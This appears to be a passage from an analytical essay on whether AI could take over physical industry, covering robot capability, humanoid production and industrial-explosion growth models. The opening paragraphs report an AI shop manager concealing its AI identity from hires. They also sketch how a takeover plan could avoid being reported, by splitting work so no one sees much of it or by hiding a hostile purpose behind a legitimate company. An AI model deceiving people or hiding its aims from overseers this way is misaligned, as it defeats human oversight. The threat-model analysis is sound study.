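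There is also some evidence of concealment. SFist reports that Luna did not tell the two people it hired, during their interviews, that an AI would be their only boss. According to a summary of Andon Labs' *We gave an AI a 3 year retail lease in SF*, Luna deliberately withheld that it was an AI when it judged that disclosure would hurt its chances of hiring someone. Like GPT-4's story about its eyesight, the concealment served the task at hand and did not require a hostile goal. In both cases the AI had to fool people about only one fact, and only briefly.

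A takeover plan would have to fool more people for longer. Suppose each person who works on it has a 1% chance of realizing that something is wrong and reporting it, independently of the others. With 100 people, the chance of at least one report is 63%, and with 1,000 it is almost certain. An AI could lower the risk by dividing the work so that nobody sees much of it, as in the 2014 story about a factory ordered in pieces. If each person's chance falls to 1 in 10,000, the chance of a report from 1,000 people is less than 10%. But a worker who doesn't know what a part is for can't notice that it won't fit, so the AI would lose the kind of judgement that saved Andon Market's electrical cover.

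An AI could avoid much of this difficulty by hiding its purpose but not its identity. Suppose it manages a legitimate company that makes robots or medicines, with the owners' approval. The employees know their boss is an AI, the products are real and the accounts are in order. They have nothing to report, because for years the AI gives the same instructions as a well-intentioned manager would. The workers in AI 2027's special economic zones are in this position. They would have grounds to refuse only when an instruction was plainly harmful, and by then the factories they had built might be able to run without them.

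## Whether AI could operate robots, and how fast they could be built

A factory can run without workers only if machines can do the workers' manual work. Companies now sell tens of thousands of humanoid robots a year, but most can't do much useful work. In *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, a published conversation, the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra asks the journalist Timothy B. Lee whether the robots are limited by bad bodies or bad brains.

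How quickly robots could become more useful depends on whether their software or their bodies are holding them back. If the problem is software, a better AI could make existing robots useful as soon as somebody installed it. *Averting a Robot Catastrophe* (Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues, 2025) warns that millions of robots may be one software update away from serving as bodies for a hostile AI. If the bodies are inadequate, someone has to design and then manufacture better ones.

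### What teleoperation shows

People have long done skilled work by teleoperation, controlling machines from a distance. Binder points out that operators have used remote manipulators to handle radioactive material since the late 1940s, and also to build underwater structures and perform surgery. Industrial arms have been stronger and more precise than human arms for over half a century, but they could not see or think, so engineers had to program every motion in advance, at great expense. Binder concludes that hardware is not the bottleneck. An AI that could do every remote job could also run a robot, because jobs such as mechanical engineering and animation already demand spatial reasoning, physical prediction and real-time control.

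Steven Byrnes, who works on AI safety, reaches the same conclusion from how fast people learn. He argues that an adult with a few hours' practice can do many different tasks with a cheap, makeshift teleoperated robot, so an AGI could too.

This inference is close to true by definition if operating robots counts as a remote job. Byrnes includes the use of unfamiliar teleoperated robots in his definition of AGI. Under a narrower definition, such as the one by Hendrycks and colleagues that leaves out motor skills, a system that can design a gearbox might still be unable to install one. The history of teleoperation doesn't settle the matter, because people have mostly used it in places they couldn't go themselves. A company that has to pay an operator anyway gains little by having them work through a robot, so there has been little reason to find out how much ordinary manual work teleoperated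 machines can do.

*Addressing the Orchestration Gap in Generalist Robots via Physical Agency* (2026) reports a more direct test, which changed only the robot's software. With π0.5, a control model from the company Physical Intelligence, the robot put a named object in the right place in 19 of 20 attempts. When it had to work out which object to move, such as the smallest one or the one a child sleeps with (a doll), it failed all 40 times. With software that had a better reasoning layer, it succeeded all 40 times. The arm was already capable of these tasks, though they were physically easy.

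### General-purpose models in control of robots

Language models have helped to run robots since 2022, but at first only as planners. A model could work out that cleaning up a spill begins with fetching a rag, but other software had to move the arm. Williams (2026), in *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*, explains that controlling movement turned out to be the bigger obstacle. Google researchers made progress on it in 2023 by further training a language model that could interpret images, using 130,000 robot demonstrations, so that it produced movements directly. General-purpose models without such training remained poor at it. When Anthropic's Frontier Red Team had language models control an arm at a low level, even the newer models in the test completed only 0 to 5.5% of tasks.

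GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, is much better, although it is a general-purpose model. It takes in camera images and outputs the next position for the gripper. Ordinary software then calculates the joint angles that will put the gripper there. An OpenAI employee connected Astra to a cheap robot arm and had it paint a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge. Williams judged the results astonishingly good by the fifth attempt.

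In *An Unexpected Robot Policy* (2026), Astra completed an average of 22.5% of attempts at 42 tasks from RoboDojo, a benchmark for robot control, which put it ahead of all 40 publicly available control programs in the comparison. The older GPT-5.5 did far worse through the same interface. This is good evidence for Binder's view that general progress in AI also improves the control of robots. However, Astra was weak at precise and coordinated movements, and the researchers had to halt their trials on real robots because it acted unsafely.

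Progress since then has been fast. 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes tests by the robotics company XDOF on real two-armed robots, with 16 tasks and 30 attempts at each. The average success rate rose from 19.6% with GPT-6 Astra to 41.2% with GPT-6.2 Astra two months later. The newer model tied a knot and unfolded a T-shirt, which no AI had managed in 143 earlier attempts. XDOF expects its test to become too easy for models before long.

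The testing company Artificial Analysis gave language models control of a simulated humanoid with three-fingered hands. Each model had five practice rounds per task and could keep only the notes and code it wrote. The company's *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra then succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts and Claude Fable 5.2 in 43. Success depends heavily on the task, as the table shows. Its first two rows come from 机器之心's *机器人领域的OpenAI，竟然是OpenAI自己？* (2026), another Chinese report.

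| Task | Robot and model | Successes |
|---|---|---|
| Put a red block in a bowl | Real arm, GPT-6 Astra | 19 of 20 |
| Fit a round puzzle piece into its slot | Real arm, GPT-6 Astra | 2 of 20 |
| Play a melody on a toy piano | Simulated humanoid, GPT-6.2 Astra | 10 of 10 |
| Fit a part onto a cart on a conveyor | Simulated humanoid, GPT-6.2 Astra | 10 of 10 |
| Put a dish in a dishwasher rack | Simulated humanoid, all models | 5 of 90 |
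| Put laundry in a washing machine | Simulated humanoid, all models | No item in any attempt |

Speed is a serious weakness. The Galbot Team's *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (2026) describes a test in which Astra needed 250 decisions for a simulated 30-second walk. The simulation paused while Astra made each decision, which took about 40 seconds, for a total of about two and three-quarter hours. When Astra tried to control a four-legged robot in real time, at 50 commands a second, it lasted five seconds.

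A large model doesn't have to control every step, though. The Galbot team also let Astra make the decisions while a smaller, faster model handled much of the movement. This setup succeeded in 48% of attempts at a selection of RoboDojo tasks and 38.7% of attempts at household tasks that involved moving around. Researchers at Stanford and Caltech gave Astra a library of ready-made movements for a Unitree G1, a small humanoid. 智东西's *加州理工学院联合斯坦福推具身系统，让GPT-6 Astra帮人干活了* (2026) reports that the robot tidied a kitchen and fetched medicine from a drawer without training in that room. It was slow enough that the researchers sped up the video considerably.

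Roboticists disagree about how much of a robot's control a large model could take over. Chong Zhang of ETH Zurich told Williams that one large model might eventually do both the reasoning and the movement. Zeyu Shen of Princeton thinks Astra is too slow to react to sudden changes and far too big to fit on a robot. The robot would still need a small model of its own in case the internet connection failed, he thinks.

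Specialized models are further ahead on repetitive work. Robotics and Automation News (2026) describes demonstrations by the company Generalist in which robots folded boxes and packed items hundreds or thousands of times with few errors. RoboHorizon's *Physical Intelligence AI Hits 92% Autonomy in Real-World Robot Trials* (2026) reports that a robot in a commercial laundry ran by itself 92% of the time. If a person had to help for the other 8%, one person could look after at most about 12 such robots, provided no two needed help at once. That would save a lot of labour, but the laundry would still need somebody there.

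### Touch and hands

Rodney Brooks, whose companies have built robots ranging from the Roomba vacuum cleaner to factory arms, thinks better software of the current kind won't be enough. In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, an essay published in September 2025, a year before Astra, he calls it "pure fantasy thinking" to expect humanoids to take over people's manual jobs within decades.

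Robot companies hope to repeat the success of speech recognition, image labelling and language models by training on huge amounts of data. Brooks replies that in all three cases engineers already knew how to capture the right signal. Telephone engineers, for instance, had worked out which parts of a sound a listener needs to understand speech. Nobody has an equivalent for touch, which we can't yet record, store and play back. Figure and Tesla, two of the best-known makers of humanoid robots, train theirs mainly on video of people at work, which doesn't capture touch.

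A human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors, including around 1,000 in each fingertip. Brooks describes two films from a laboratory at Umeå University in Sweden. In the first, a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. In the second, her fingertips are anaesthetized, and she fumbles with several matches and takes four times as long.

The films show how much touch helps, but the woman does light the match. A robot working nonstop at a quarter of human speed would do 42 hours of human work a week, about as much as one full-time employee. When a reader suggested that slow robots could still be useful, Brooks answered that speed was not his point, because he thinks robots won't learn such tasks at all with current methods. The woman had an advantage over a robot because she had learned to light matches with working fingertips and could still feel forces in the rest of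 her hand.

Brooks also says that nobody has made jointed robot fingers strong and durable enough for real industrial use. Most robots still grip things between two parallel fingers, a design from the 1960s.

The results from late 2026 count against Brooks less than one might expect. He quotes the roboticist Benjie Holson, who had already noted that folding T-shirts takes little force, no feeling in the fingers and a precision of only one to three centimetres. So the unfolded T-shirt doesn't refute him. He would also expect tasks like fitting the puzzle piece, which Astra managed only twice in 20 attempts, to go badly, but the knot is harder for him to explain.

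A skilled person could operate the same robot on tasks where an AI fails, to test whether the hardware or the software is the problem. If the person succeeded, the problem would be the software; if not, it would probably be the robot's hand or its sensors. Holson thinks current teleoperation is poor because the operator feels almost nothing and can do little with the robot's fingers except open and close them. An AI that learns from recordings of teleoperation has the same limitations.

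People could also adapt the work to the robot. Binder notes that amputees farm and weld with split-hook prostheses, which have two rigid fingers worked by a cable and no sense of touch. He adds that a robot could have a tool mounted on its arm instead of holding one. Lee suggests that machines might get bigger knobs. Brooks himself describes how soft packaging for online orders developed alongside the suction cups that pick it up. He expects plenty of robots in 15 years, many with wheels and simple grippers, and predicts that people will still call them humanoids.

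This makes hands less of an obstacle in a new factory designed for robots. It helps much less with existing equipment, such as power stations and mines, because people built it for human hands and an AI would need it to keep working in the meantime.

Walking robots can also be dangerous to people nearby. A robot twice as tall as another of the same shape has about eight times the mass, and current designs stay upright by putting a lot of energy into their legs, so a falling one can badly injure someone. Brooks advises people to stay three metres away from a full-size walking robot. This is a strong objection to using humanoids in homes and hospitals, but it hardly matters in a factory without people.

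### Wear, repair and slow roll-outs

Lee agrees with Brooks about hands, but he worries more about cost and durability. He imagines a prototype that costs a million dollars, runs for an hour or two on a battery and needs repairs after a few days, whereas a human body can work for decades.

Lee's main example is Starship, a company whose delivery robots are boxes on wheels that carry lunches along pavements at four miles an hour. Lee visited the company at a university campus and wrote that such robots seemed about to be everywhere. Six years later the company is much bigger, but the robots still aren't everywhere, even though they needed no major breakthrough in hardware. Lee isn't sure why, but he suspects that making the robots reliable and easy to repair took a lot of engineering, that people still had to maintain them, and that the business wasn't very profitable.

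Lee's other example is Waymo's driverless taxis. Ten years ago, Waymo's software handled 99% of situations correctly, but it was very hard to predict how long it would take to reach 99.99%. The software now works, but Lee expects Waymo to need years more to build the cars and get permission to use them.

These examples support different conclusions. Waymo's long delay was mainly a software problem, as Lee acknowledges, so it fits Cotra's view that brains are the bigger bottleneck, and an AGI might have shortened it a good deal. Starship's difficulties seem to have been mostly practical and financial, and better software wouldn't stop a wheel from wearing out. But Starship competes with people who will deliver a lunch for a few dollars. A robot that could do most manual jobs would be worth far more, so its makers could afford to spend more on fixing it.

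Binder calculates that a $30,000 robot working around the clock in place of someone who costs $30 an hour would pay for itself in six weeks. It would save $5,040 a week. At a quarter of the speed, it would save $1,260 a week and take almost six months to pay for itself, not counting repairs. Lee describes a robot that has to go back to the factory every week because a motor in its elbow has worn out. If Binder's robot needed that repair every week, it would make money only if each repair cost less than about $5,000 at full speed, or about $1,260 at a quarter of the speed.

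Lee expects companies to prefer specialized machines for most work. A robot bolted to the floor is cheaper and more durable than a humanoid, and can do most of a job if a person puts a box of parts beside it. If he is right, output may grow enormously without many humanoids, and people would still be needed for the last few per cent of nearly every job.

### How many humanoids there are

In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a study for the research group Epoch AI, Denain and Rivière (2026) estimate that manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025, and that production had been doubling every six months since 2022. If that trend continued, manufacturers would make about 75 million a year by 2031. They warn against relying on the trend, because it started from a few hundred robots and most buyers wanted them for research or marketing. Production of robotic arms, a much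 older product, is about 570,000 a year and doubles roughly every eight years.

Shipments have kept growing in 2026. The analyst firm Counterpoint Research (2026) counted more than 22,000 humanoids shipped in the first half of the year, nearly four times as many as a year earlier. 东方财富网's *机构：今年Q3全球人形机器人出货突破1.6万台* (2026) reports that the firm counted more than 16,000 in the third quarter, bringing the year's total to over 38,000. If fourth-quarter shipments only match the third quarter's, about 54,000 humanoids will have shipped in 2026, 3.4 times Denain and Rivière's figure for 2025. That means a doubling time of just under seven months.

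Counts of humanoid robot shipments vary by source. For the first half of 2026, TechNode's *Chinese Makers Accounted for More Than 97% of Global Humanoid Robot Shipments* (2026) gives a global total of about 19,100. The head of a Chinese industry body claimed more than 40,000 for China alone, according to 廖 (2026), in *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push*. Some of the gap may come from different definitions of a humanoid. Unitree, for instance, excludes wheeled robots from the roughly 18,000 humanoids it says it has made to date, according to Gasgoo's *Unitree Robotics rolls out around 18,000 humanoid robots to date* (2026). American companies are far behind. Fortune (2026) cites an estimate that Figure and Tesla each shipped a few hundred humanoids or fewer in 2025.

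Few of these robots make or move goods. In the first half of 2026, over 60% went to entertainment, research and the production of training data. Manufacturing took 13% and warehouses and logistics 5%, together about 4,000 robots. Most of the growth in the third quarter came from parks, shops and other public places. *Global Humanoid Robot Installations Reach 16,000 Units in 2025*, an earlier forecast by the same firm, Counterpoint Research, put logistics, manufacturing and the car industry at 72% of installations in 2027, which would require a very abrupt change.

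### Production after a breakthrough

Denain and Rivière ask what would happen if robots suddenly became able to do most manual tasks, so that demand was almost unlimited and money was no obstacle. They look first at earlier emergencies. American production of fighter planes grew by a factor of 1.25 a year before the Second World War and 2.8 a year during it, an acceleration of about 2.2 times. Soviet tank production accelerated by about 1.4 times. Denain and Rivière take 1.4 to 2.2 as the range for the most comparable cases. This range leaves out American synthetic rubber, where production went from almost no growth to a factor of 4.65 a year, and small military drones after the invasion of Ukraine, where production accelerated by only about 1.2 times.

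Denain and Rivière then suppose that the breakthrough comes at the end of 2027, when they expect the world to be making about 200,000 humanoids a year, with production doubling every nine months, or growing about 2.5 times a year. The figure for the third quarter of 2026 is equivalent to 64,000 a year, so production is on course to reach 200,000 by then even if growth slows somewhat. After the breakthrough, the historical range would raise annual growth to between 3.5 and 5.5 times. Over three years, this would multiply production by 44 to 170, to roughly 9 to 34 million a year, which they round to 10 to 30 million.

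Factories would probably keep production below that. Tesla's Shanghai plant produced its first trial cars eight months after construction began, and Denain and Rivière think 6 to 9 months is realistic for a robot factory in China. Most Western countries would need more than two years to build a new plant, but could convert an existing car factory in 6 to 10 months. Making 10 million humanoids a year would take about 110 million square feet of factory, 20 times the floor space of Tesla's Texas plant. Some 40,000 people could build the factories and 40,000 to 120,000 could run them, so labour isn't a serious constraint. The floor space estimate is less certain, because it assumes that a factory owned by the American company Agility will reach 60% of its target of 10,000 robots a year, and it now makes 500 at most. The assumption is still reasonable, since car factories make about as many vehicles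 per square foot as the estimate assumes for robots.

### The limit set by reducers

Robot makers could get most of the parts they need. Even a million humanoids a year would use less than 0.1% of the world's cameras. The part most likely to run short is the precision reducer, a gearbox between a motor and a joint. Electric motors spin fast with little turning force, but a knee or shoulder has to move slowly and carry a load. A reducer lowers the speed and raises the force. At a ratio of 100 to 1, it converts a motor's 3,000 turns a minute into 30 at the joint, with nearly 100 times the turning force.

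A humanoid has 20 to 40 reducers, depending on the design. Denain and Rivière divide the world's annual output of each type by the number that a fairly simple humanoid needs:

| Type of reducer | Made per year | Needed per humanoid | Humanoids per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planetary, for joints that carry heavy loads, such as thighs | 3 million | 6 | 500,000 |
| Cycloidal, often for elbows | 2 million | 4 | 500,000 |
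| Strain wave, for wrists and other tight spaces | 12 million | 12 | 1,000,000 |

Current output of the scarcest types of reducer would allow at most 500,000 humanoids to be built a year, about 30 times as many as in 2025. The practical limit is lower because other industries need reducers too. If humanoid production kept doubling every seven months, it would reach 500,000 a year in 2028.

Better hands would make the reducer shortage worse. Tesla's latest design has about 50 actuators in each hand, and if other makers copied it, each robot might need three times as many reducers. Repairs would also require reducers. If the part that failed every week in Lee's example were a reducer, a robot would need 52 replacements a year, more than twice the number used to build it.

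However, suppliers can expand. Reducers need precision of a few thousandths of a millimetre, but they don't need the clean rooms that make chip factories so expensive. Denain and Rivière expect output to quadruple by 2030 on current plans. They think it could grow 10 to 30 times after a breakthrough, enough for 5 to 15 million humanoids a year.

They combine these limits to estimate how many robots the world could be making per year by the end of 2030. The higher estimates assume that suppliers expand aggressively and factories open on time.

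| Type | Made in 2025 | Achievable by the end of 2030 | Higher but plausible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 1.5 to 3 million | 5 to 10 million |
| Four-legged robots | 81,000 | 2 to 5 million | 8 to 15 million |
| Drones | 16 million | 100 to 200 million | 300 to 500 million |

These would be very large industries, but they would not replace the human workforce by 2030. Ten million humanoids working around the clock at human speed would do as much as 42 million full-time employees, or little more than 1% of the world's workers. Lee thinks it would take 10 to 20 years to get from a good prototype to 100 million or a billion cheap, repairable robots. If production reached 2 million a year at the end of 2030 and then doubled every year, the total would pass 100 million in about 2036, eight years after the breakthrough and only slightly sooner than Lee's lower figure. If production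 instead started from 10 million a year, the total would pass 100 million around the end of 2033.

Denain and Rivière mostly leave out robots that help build more robots, which they expect to matter only once many are already at work. They also assume that ordinary human engineers and managers run the expansion. A superintelligent AI might do this much better, perhaps by designing a good hand that needs fewer reducers or by getting new production lines to work on the first attempt.

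AI 2027 depends heavily on such help. In its scenario, special economic zones make a million robots a month by the end of 2028, a rate of 12 million a year. On Denain and Rivière's schedule, much of 2028 is spent building factories, and 10 million humanoids a year is near the top of their plausible range two years later.

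## How fast automated mines, factories and power plants could multiply

Some researchers expect an industrial explosion, in which automated factories and robots build more factories and robots and physical growth accelerates. Production could then grow much faster than it did in past booms. In their research note for Forethought, Davidson and Hadshar describe three stages. They estimate that output would rise roughly tenfold in the first stage, when AI directs human workers. In the second, robots and other machines take over the physical work. In the third, machines on the scale of molecules do the building.

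Automated mines and factories can multiply as a group, without any single robot being able to copy itself, as long as the group makes everything it needs. For example, one factory can make motors, another can make the machine tools that cut the motors' parts, and a mine can supply metal to both. If the group can't make some part, its growth still depends on whoever supplies that part.

Davidson and Hadshar expect automated industry to start expanding later than AI itself starts improving rapidly, and to progress more slowly, because robots take years to manufacture in large numbers and copies of an AI don't.

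### Two estimates of the first doubling

The number of robots in the world last doubled in about six years. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that fully automated factories could double that number in about one year, using today's physical technology and plentiful AI to control it. They reach this estimate in two ways.

The first estimate compares the value of what factories produce in a year with the value of the factories themselves. If a factory worth $1 billion makes $1 billion of new equipment a year, the stock of equipment can double in a year. For American manufacturing as a whole, the note gives $2.6bn of value produced in 2022 and $5.4bn of physical capital, citing the US Bureau of Economic Analysis. Both figures must be meant as trillions. Private US businesses own about $27 trillion of equipment and structures, according to the bureau, and manufacturers must own far more than one five-thousandth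 of that. With the corrected figures, manufacturers own a fifth of that capital and produce about a tenth of American GDP, which is roughly their actual share. The error doesn't affect the estimate, which depends only on the ratio of the two figures and implies a doubling time of about two years. Davidson and Hadshar shorten this to a year or less, mainly because they think very capable AI could get two to four times as much out of the same machinery.

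The second way is to calculate how soon a robot could earn the price of another robot. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that works three times as many hours, and twice as well as the average person, would do $240,000 of work a year. If it costs $100,000, it earns the price of another robot in five months. But that price includes only a small share of the factory's cost, because the maker expects to use the factory for perhaps ten years. If the number of factories has to double along with the robots, each robot's price must cover much more of a factory, and someone has to build that factory in weeks. Davidson and Hadshar think these problems mostly disappear at a doubling time of two years. They then allow for cheaper planning and design, and again arrive at a doubling time of about a year.

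Both estimates start with a doubling time of about two years and shorten it to one by assuming large gains from AI, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. The note's appendix concludes with a more cautious estimate than the main text, putting initial doubling times "on the order of a few years".

Growth would speed up if robots became cheaper to make. Davidson and Hadshar use cost data from other industries to estimate this effect, and they expect the growth rate to double after the number of robots has doubled between one and five times. Suppose the first doubling takes a year and the pace doubles after every three doublings. The first three doublings take three years, the next three take 18 months and the next three take nine months. However many follow, the total never exceeds six years, so something outside the formula must eventually stop the process. Davidson and Hadshar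 look to living things for a speed limit. Fruit fly populations can double in days, and rat populations in about six weeks. These animals show that fast copying is physically possible, but they live on food that other organisms have made, whereas a robot factory has to start from ore.

### An economy with one good

A better estimate has to include mines and power plants as well as factories. Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), attempts such an estimate in the series *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), which grew out of a project Karnofsky started.

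The method is easiest to follow in an imaginary economy that makes a single good, which serves both as raw material and as machinery. Three numbers describe it:

- *a* is the share of output that production uses up;
- *b* is the amount of capital needed for each unit of yearly output;
- *d* is the share of capital that wears out each year.

Suppose the economy makes 100 units a year, with *a* = 0.4, *b* = 1.2 and *d* = 0.05. Production uses up 40 units and leaves 60. The economy has 120 units of capital, of which 6 wear out and need replacing. The other 54 units become new capital, so capital grows at a rate of 54/120, or 0.45 a year. In general:

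*g* = (1 − *a*)/*b* − *d*

If new capital starts producing immediately, growth compounds continuously and the doubling time is 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2) divided by *g*, or about 1.5 years here. If each unit of output needed 1.5 units of capital instead of 1.2, *g* would fall to 0.35 and the doubling time would rise to about two years.

The fraction (1 − *a*)/*b* is the number of machines that one machine can build per year. Trammell and Korinek's growth model represents this number as *A* and doesn't specify its value, but government statistics make it possible to estimate it.

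### From one good to 398 industries

With more than one industry, growth also depends on what each industry needs from the others. Suppose an economy makes only machines and electricity, and nothing wears out. Making one unit of machines a year takes one unit of machines as capital and half a unit of electricity. Making one unit of electricity a year takes two units of machines as capital. To make 100 units of machines a year, the economy therefore needs 100 units of capital in its machine factories and another 100 in its power plants. The 100 new units add half to that total, so the economy grows at 0.5 a year. If power plants needed twice as much capital and machine factories stayed the same, growth would fall to 0.33 a year.

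An input-output table contains the information needed to do this for a real economy. It is an official account of what each industry buys from every other industry to make its product. The economist Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s. According to Binder, he used it in 1945 to project how much steel the US would need in 1950, and was right to within a couple of percentage points. This is a good sign for the method, though he applied it to an economy that relied on human workers, not an automated one.

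Binder combines the US tables for 2017, which cover 398 industries, with data on how much equipment each industry owns and how fast it wears out. He also adds about $7 trillion of roads, water systems and public power plants that private industry relies on. If *x* is the list of every industry's output, steady growth at rate *g* has to satisfy

*x* = *Ux* + *Wx* + *g* *Cx*

where *U* gives the inputs that production uses up, *W* the replacements for worn-out capital and *C* the capital that each industry needs. With one industry, this reduces to the earlier formula. With 398, there is one mix of industries that can keep growing in step at the highest possible rate. That rate is the von Neumann growth rate, named after the mathematician John von Neumann: the fastest steady rate at which an economy can grow if it reinvests everything it makes.

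Binder finds that if labour were free and plants ran as they do now, the growth rate would be 0.61 a year, which means doubling in 1.1 years. Many plants now stand idle at night and at weekends. If they all ran around the clock with realistic breaks for maintenance, as in a wartime emergency, the rate would be 0.85. If they never stopped, it would be 1.38. Binder expects an automated economy's growth rate to fall between these last two figures. He assumes that machines wear out no faster when they work longer hours. If wear rose in proportion to output, the growth rate would be lower by about 0.025 with emergency running and 0.09 with nonstop running.

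The result also holds outside the United States. Binder repeated the free-labour calculation for 18 rich countries, using less detailed tables. Excluding Ireland and the United Kingdom, whose data have known problems, the rates range from 0.39 in Germany to 0.68 in France, with the US at 0.54.

### What robots and computers would cost

Robot labour costs money, so Binder adds two industries to the table, one that makes robot bodies and one that runs data centres. In his central case, a robot costs $30,000 and replaces about four full-time workers because it works day and night. A server with eight AI chips costs $425,000, including its share of the building, cooling and power supply, and does as much mental work as about 130 workers.

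With emergency running, these costs lower the growth rate only from 0.85 to 0.79. In the fastest-growing mix of industries, robot manufacturing accounts for 1.4% of output and data centres for 0.5%. Most of the rest is construction, machinery, metals and other things that factories need whether people or robots work in them.

Binder also tries a pessimistic case in which both robots and computing cost ten times as much, and growth falls to 0.46. This partly answers Lee's worry that robots would wear out quickly. A growing economy has to buy robots both to replace those that fail and to add to the total, so the yearly cost per robot is roughly its price multiplied by the sum of the wear rate and the growth rate. By that measure, a $300,000 robot that wears out at an ordinary 15% a year is about as expensive as a $30,000 robot that lasts two months. A robot that needs a new elbow motor every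 week might still cost no more than that, provided that other robots can fit the motor.

### Why ore hardly matters and oil does

Fast growth would use up the best deposits, so miners would have to process more rock for each tonne of metal. Copper is the hardest case among the bulk metals. The average ore contained about 2% copper in 1900 and contains about 0.5% today. People still use nearly all the copper ever mined, in buildings, cables and equipment, so doubling the world's capital means mining roughly that much again. Binder estimates that the ore would then contain about 0.37% copper and that copper mines would need 1.4 times as much equipment per tonne as today. For an economy ten times today's size, they would need 3.3 times as much.

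This does little to the growth rate, because mining is such a small part of the economy. Even if mines for copper, nickel, lead and zinc needed 20 times as much capital, growth would fall only from 0.79 to 0.75. Binder estimates that all metals together would realistically lower it by about 0.02. Aluminium can also replace copper in most electrical uses, though the cables and motors would be somewhat bulkier, and its ore is plentiful. There may be a real barrier below about 0.1% copper, where the atoms sit inside ordinary rock instead of in separate grains of ore, and extraction could take hundreds of times more energy. An economy ten times today's size would come close to that limit.

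Oil differs from copper because people burn most of it. They have used about 1,570 billion barrels so far, and present technology could recover about 1,500 billion more. Binder estimates that doubling the world's capital would take 700 to 1,000 billion barrels, and reaching five times today's capital would take 2,500 to 3,500 billion, which is more than the recoverable supply. An economy that doubled every 1.2 years would reach that point in less than three years. Gas would last for several doublings and coal for many more, but burning that much coal would be catastrophic for the climate.

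The alternative is to run nearly everything on electricity. Power plants that burn no fuel need more capital, and storage needs still more. Assuming emergency running and projected costs for 2030, Binder finds a growth rate of 0.79 for today's mix, 0.50 for a grid that relies on nuclear plants, and 0.45 for one that relies on solar panels with four hours of batteries. He leaves out the long-distance lines and the backup for cloudy weeks that a real solar grid would need.

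### Construction time and consumption

A half-built factory produces nothing, but it ties up steel and machinery that could have been used to make more machinery. This matters much more when growth is fast. In an economy growing at a continuous rate of 0.8 a year, everything else would grow fivefold during a two-year construction project. Builders add materials gradually, so the average piece of a building sits idle for only about half the construction time. Binder assumes an average wait of six months for buildings, which corresponds to a year of construction, and one month for equipment.

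The table shows his growth rates per year as he adds each cost to the ones above it.

| Step | Plants run as they do now | Emergency running | Every hour of the week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 0.61 | 0.85 | 1.38 |
| Robots and computing | 0.56 | 0.79 | 1.26 |
| Twice as much capital for mining and fossil fuels | 0.51 | 0.70 | 1.20 |
| Waiting for buildings and equipment | 0.45 | 0.59 | 0.95 |
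| People consume part of the output | 0.23 | 0.32 | 0.57 |

Before subtracting consumption, the economy grows at 0.59 to 0.95 a year and doubles every nine months to 1.2 years. The last row depends on how strongly people prefer consuming now to consuming later, which is hard to predict. With Binder's illustrative choice, the doubling time is 1.2 to 2.2 years. Countries in an arms race might consume much less.

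The third row looks too generous. Binder means it to cover both poorer ore and the switch away from fossil fuels, but 0.70 is well above his figures for an electric economy. Applying the same waiting times to those figures gives about 0.40 for solar power with batteries and 0.44 for nuclear power. With emergency running, an economy that had stopped burning fossil fuels would therefore double in about 1.6 to 1.7 years instead of 1.2. That is still far faster than today's world economy, which takes more than 20 years to double.

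### Why the first doubling takes longer

These rates apply to an economy that already has the best mix of industries for growth. Binder's figures show that the American economy is very far from that mix.

| Industry | Share of US output now | Share at maximum growth |
|---|---|---|
| Construction | 4.7% | 19.5% |
| Machinery | 1.1% | 17.1% |
| Primary metals | 0.6% | 6.7% |
| Fabricated metal products | 1.0% | 6.4% |
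| Electronics | 1.1% | 6.4% |

Most of what Americans now produce, such as restaurant meals and medical care, can't be turned into machine tools. Their houses and shops wouldn't help much either, because people are using them and they make poor factories.

Binder has also modelled the change from today's mix to the fast-growing one, starting on the day that AI can do all the work. In this model, output of machinery and metals doubles within months, since the country makes so little of either that a small shift of resources is enough. Electricity takes much longer because it is already a large industry, its plants need a lot of capital, and every other growing industry needs more of it at the same time. Its output doubles in about four years and again in another two. By then the mix is nearly the fast-growing one, and growth approaches the maximum rate.

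How soon total output doubles depends surprisingly little on how much people invest at the start. If they invest 13% of output in the automated sector each year, about what the US now spends on physical capital, total output doubles in roughly five years. If they invest only 0.1%, it doubles in roughly twelve. The second investment is 130 times smaller, but a sector that doubles every year grows 128-fold in seven years. A small country or a single rich company could therefore start an industrial explosion if it had machines that could do everything and was able to protect them for a decade.

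The model passes 20 million robots after about four years. AI 2027's special economic zones, which double every year, would reach that number in about two. That pace is close to Binder's maximum rate, but the scenario leaves very little time for the economy's composition to change first.

### Whether chips would hold everything up

Some critics expect chip production to be the bottleneck. Chip factories are among the most complicated things people build, their machines take a long time to deliver, and a single Dutch company, ASML, makes the lithography machines needed for the most advanced chips. These critics think that even with unlimited money, the output of such chips would not double every year.

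The first reply is that the economy wouldn't need very many chips. Binder uses an estimate by the researcher Joe Carlsmith that a computer could match a human brain with 10¹⁵ operations a second. One of the servers in the model could then control 30 robots at once, and 10 million robots would need about 2.7 million chips. But Carlsmith's plausible range spans a factor of 10,000. If matching a brain took 100 times more operations a second, the same robots would need 270 million chips. Early robot controllers may well be at the high end of that range, since GPT-6 Astra took about 40 seconds to make each decision when it controlled a simulated walking robot.

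Long delivery times also don't limit the rate of growth by themselves, because manufacturers can start building more plants earlier. In an economy growing at 0.6 a year, an industry whose plants take two years to build has to start about 3.3 plants for every one it finishes. This works once growth is steady, but in the first few years nobody will have started those plants unless investors expected the boom.

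Binder doubts that chips would be the bottleneck but hasn't studied the question in detail. His model isn't well suited to settling it because, for lack of more detailed data, he assumes that a chip factory needs as much capital per dollar of output as the average electronics manufacturer, and it probably needs much more. Chips therefore seem more likely to delay the start of an industrial explosion than to prevent one, unless AI continues to use them very inefficiently.

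### Tasks that machines can't do

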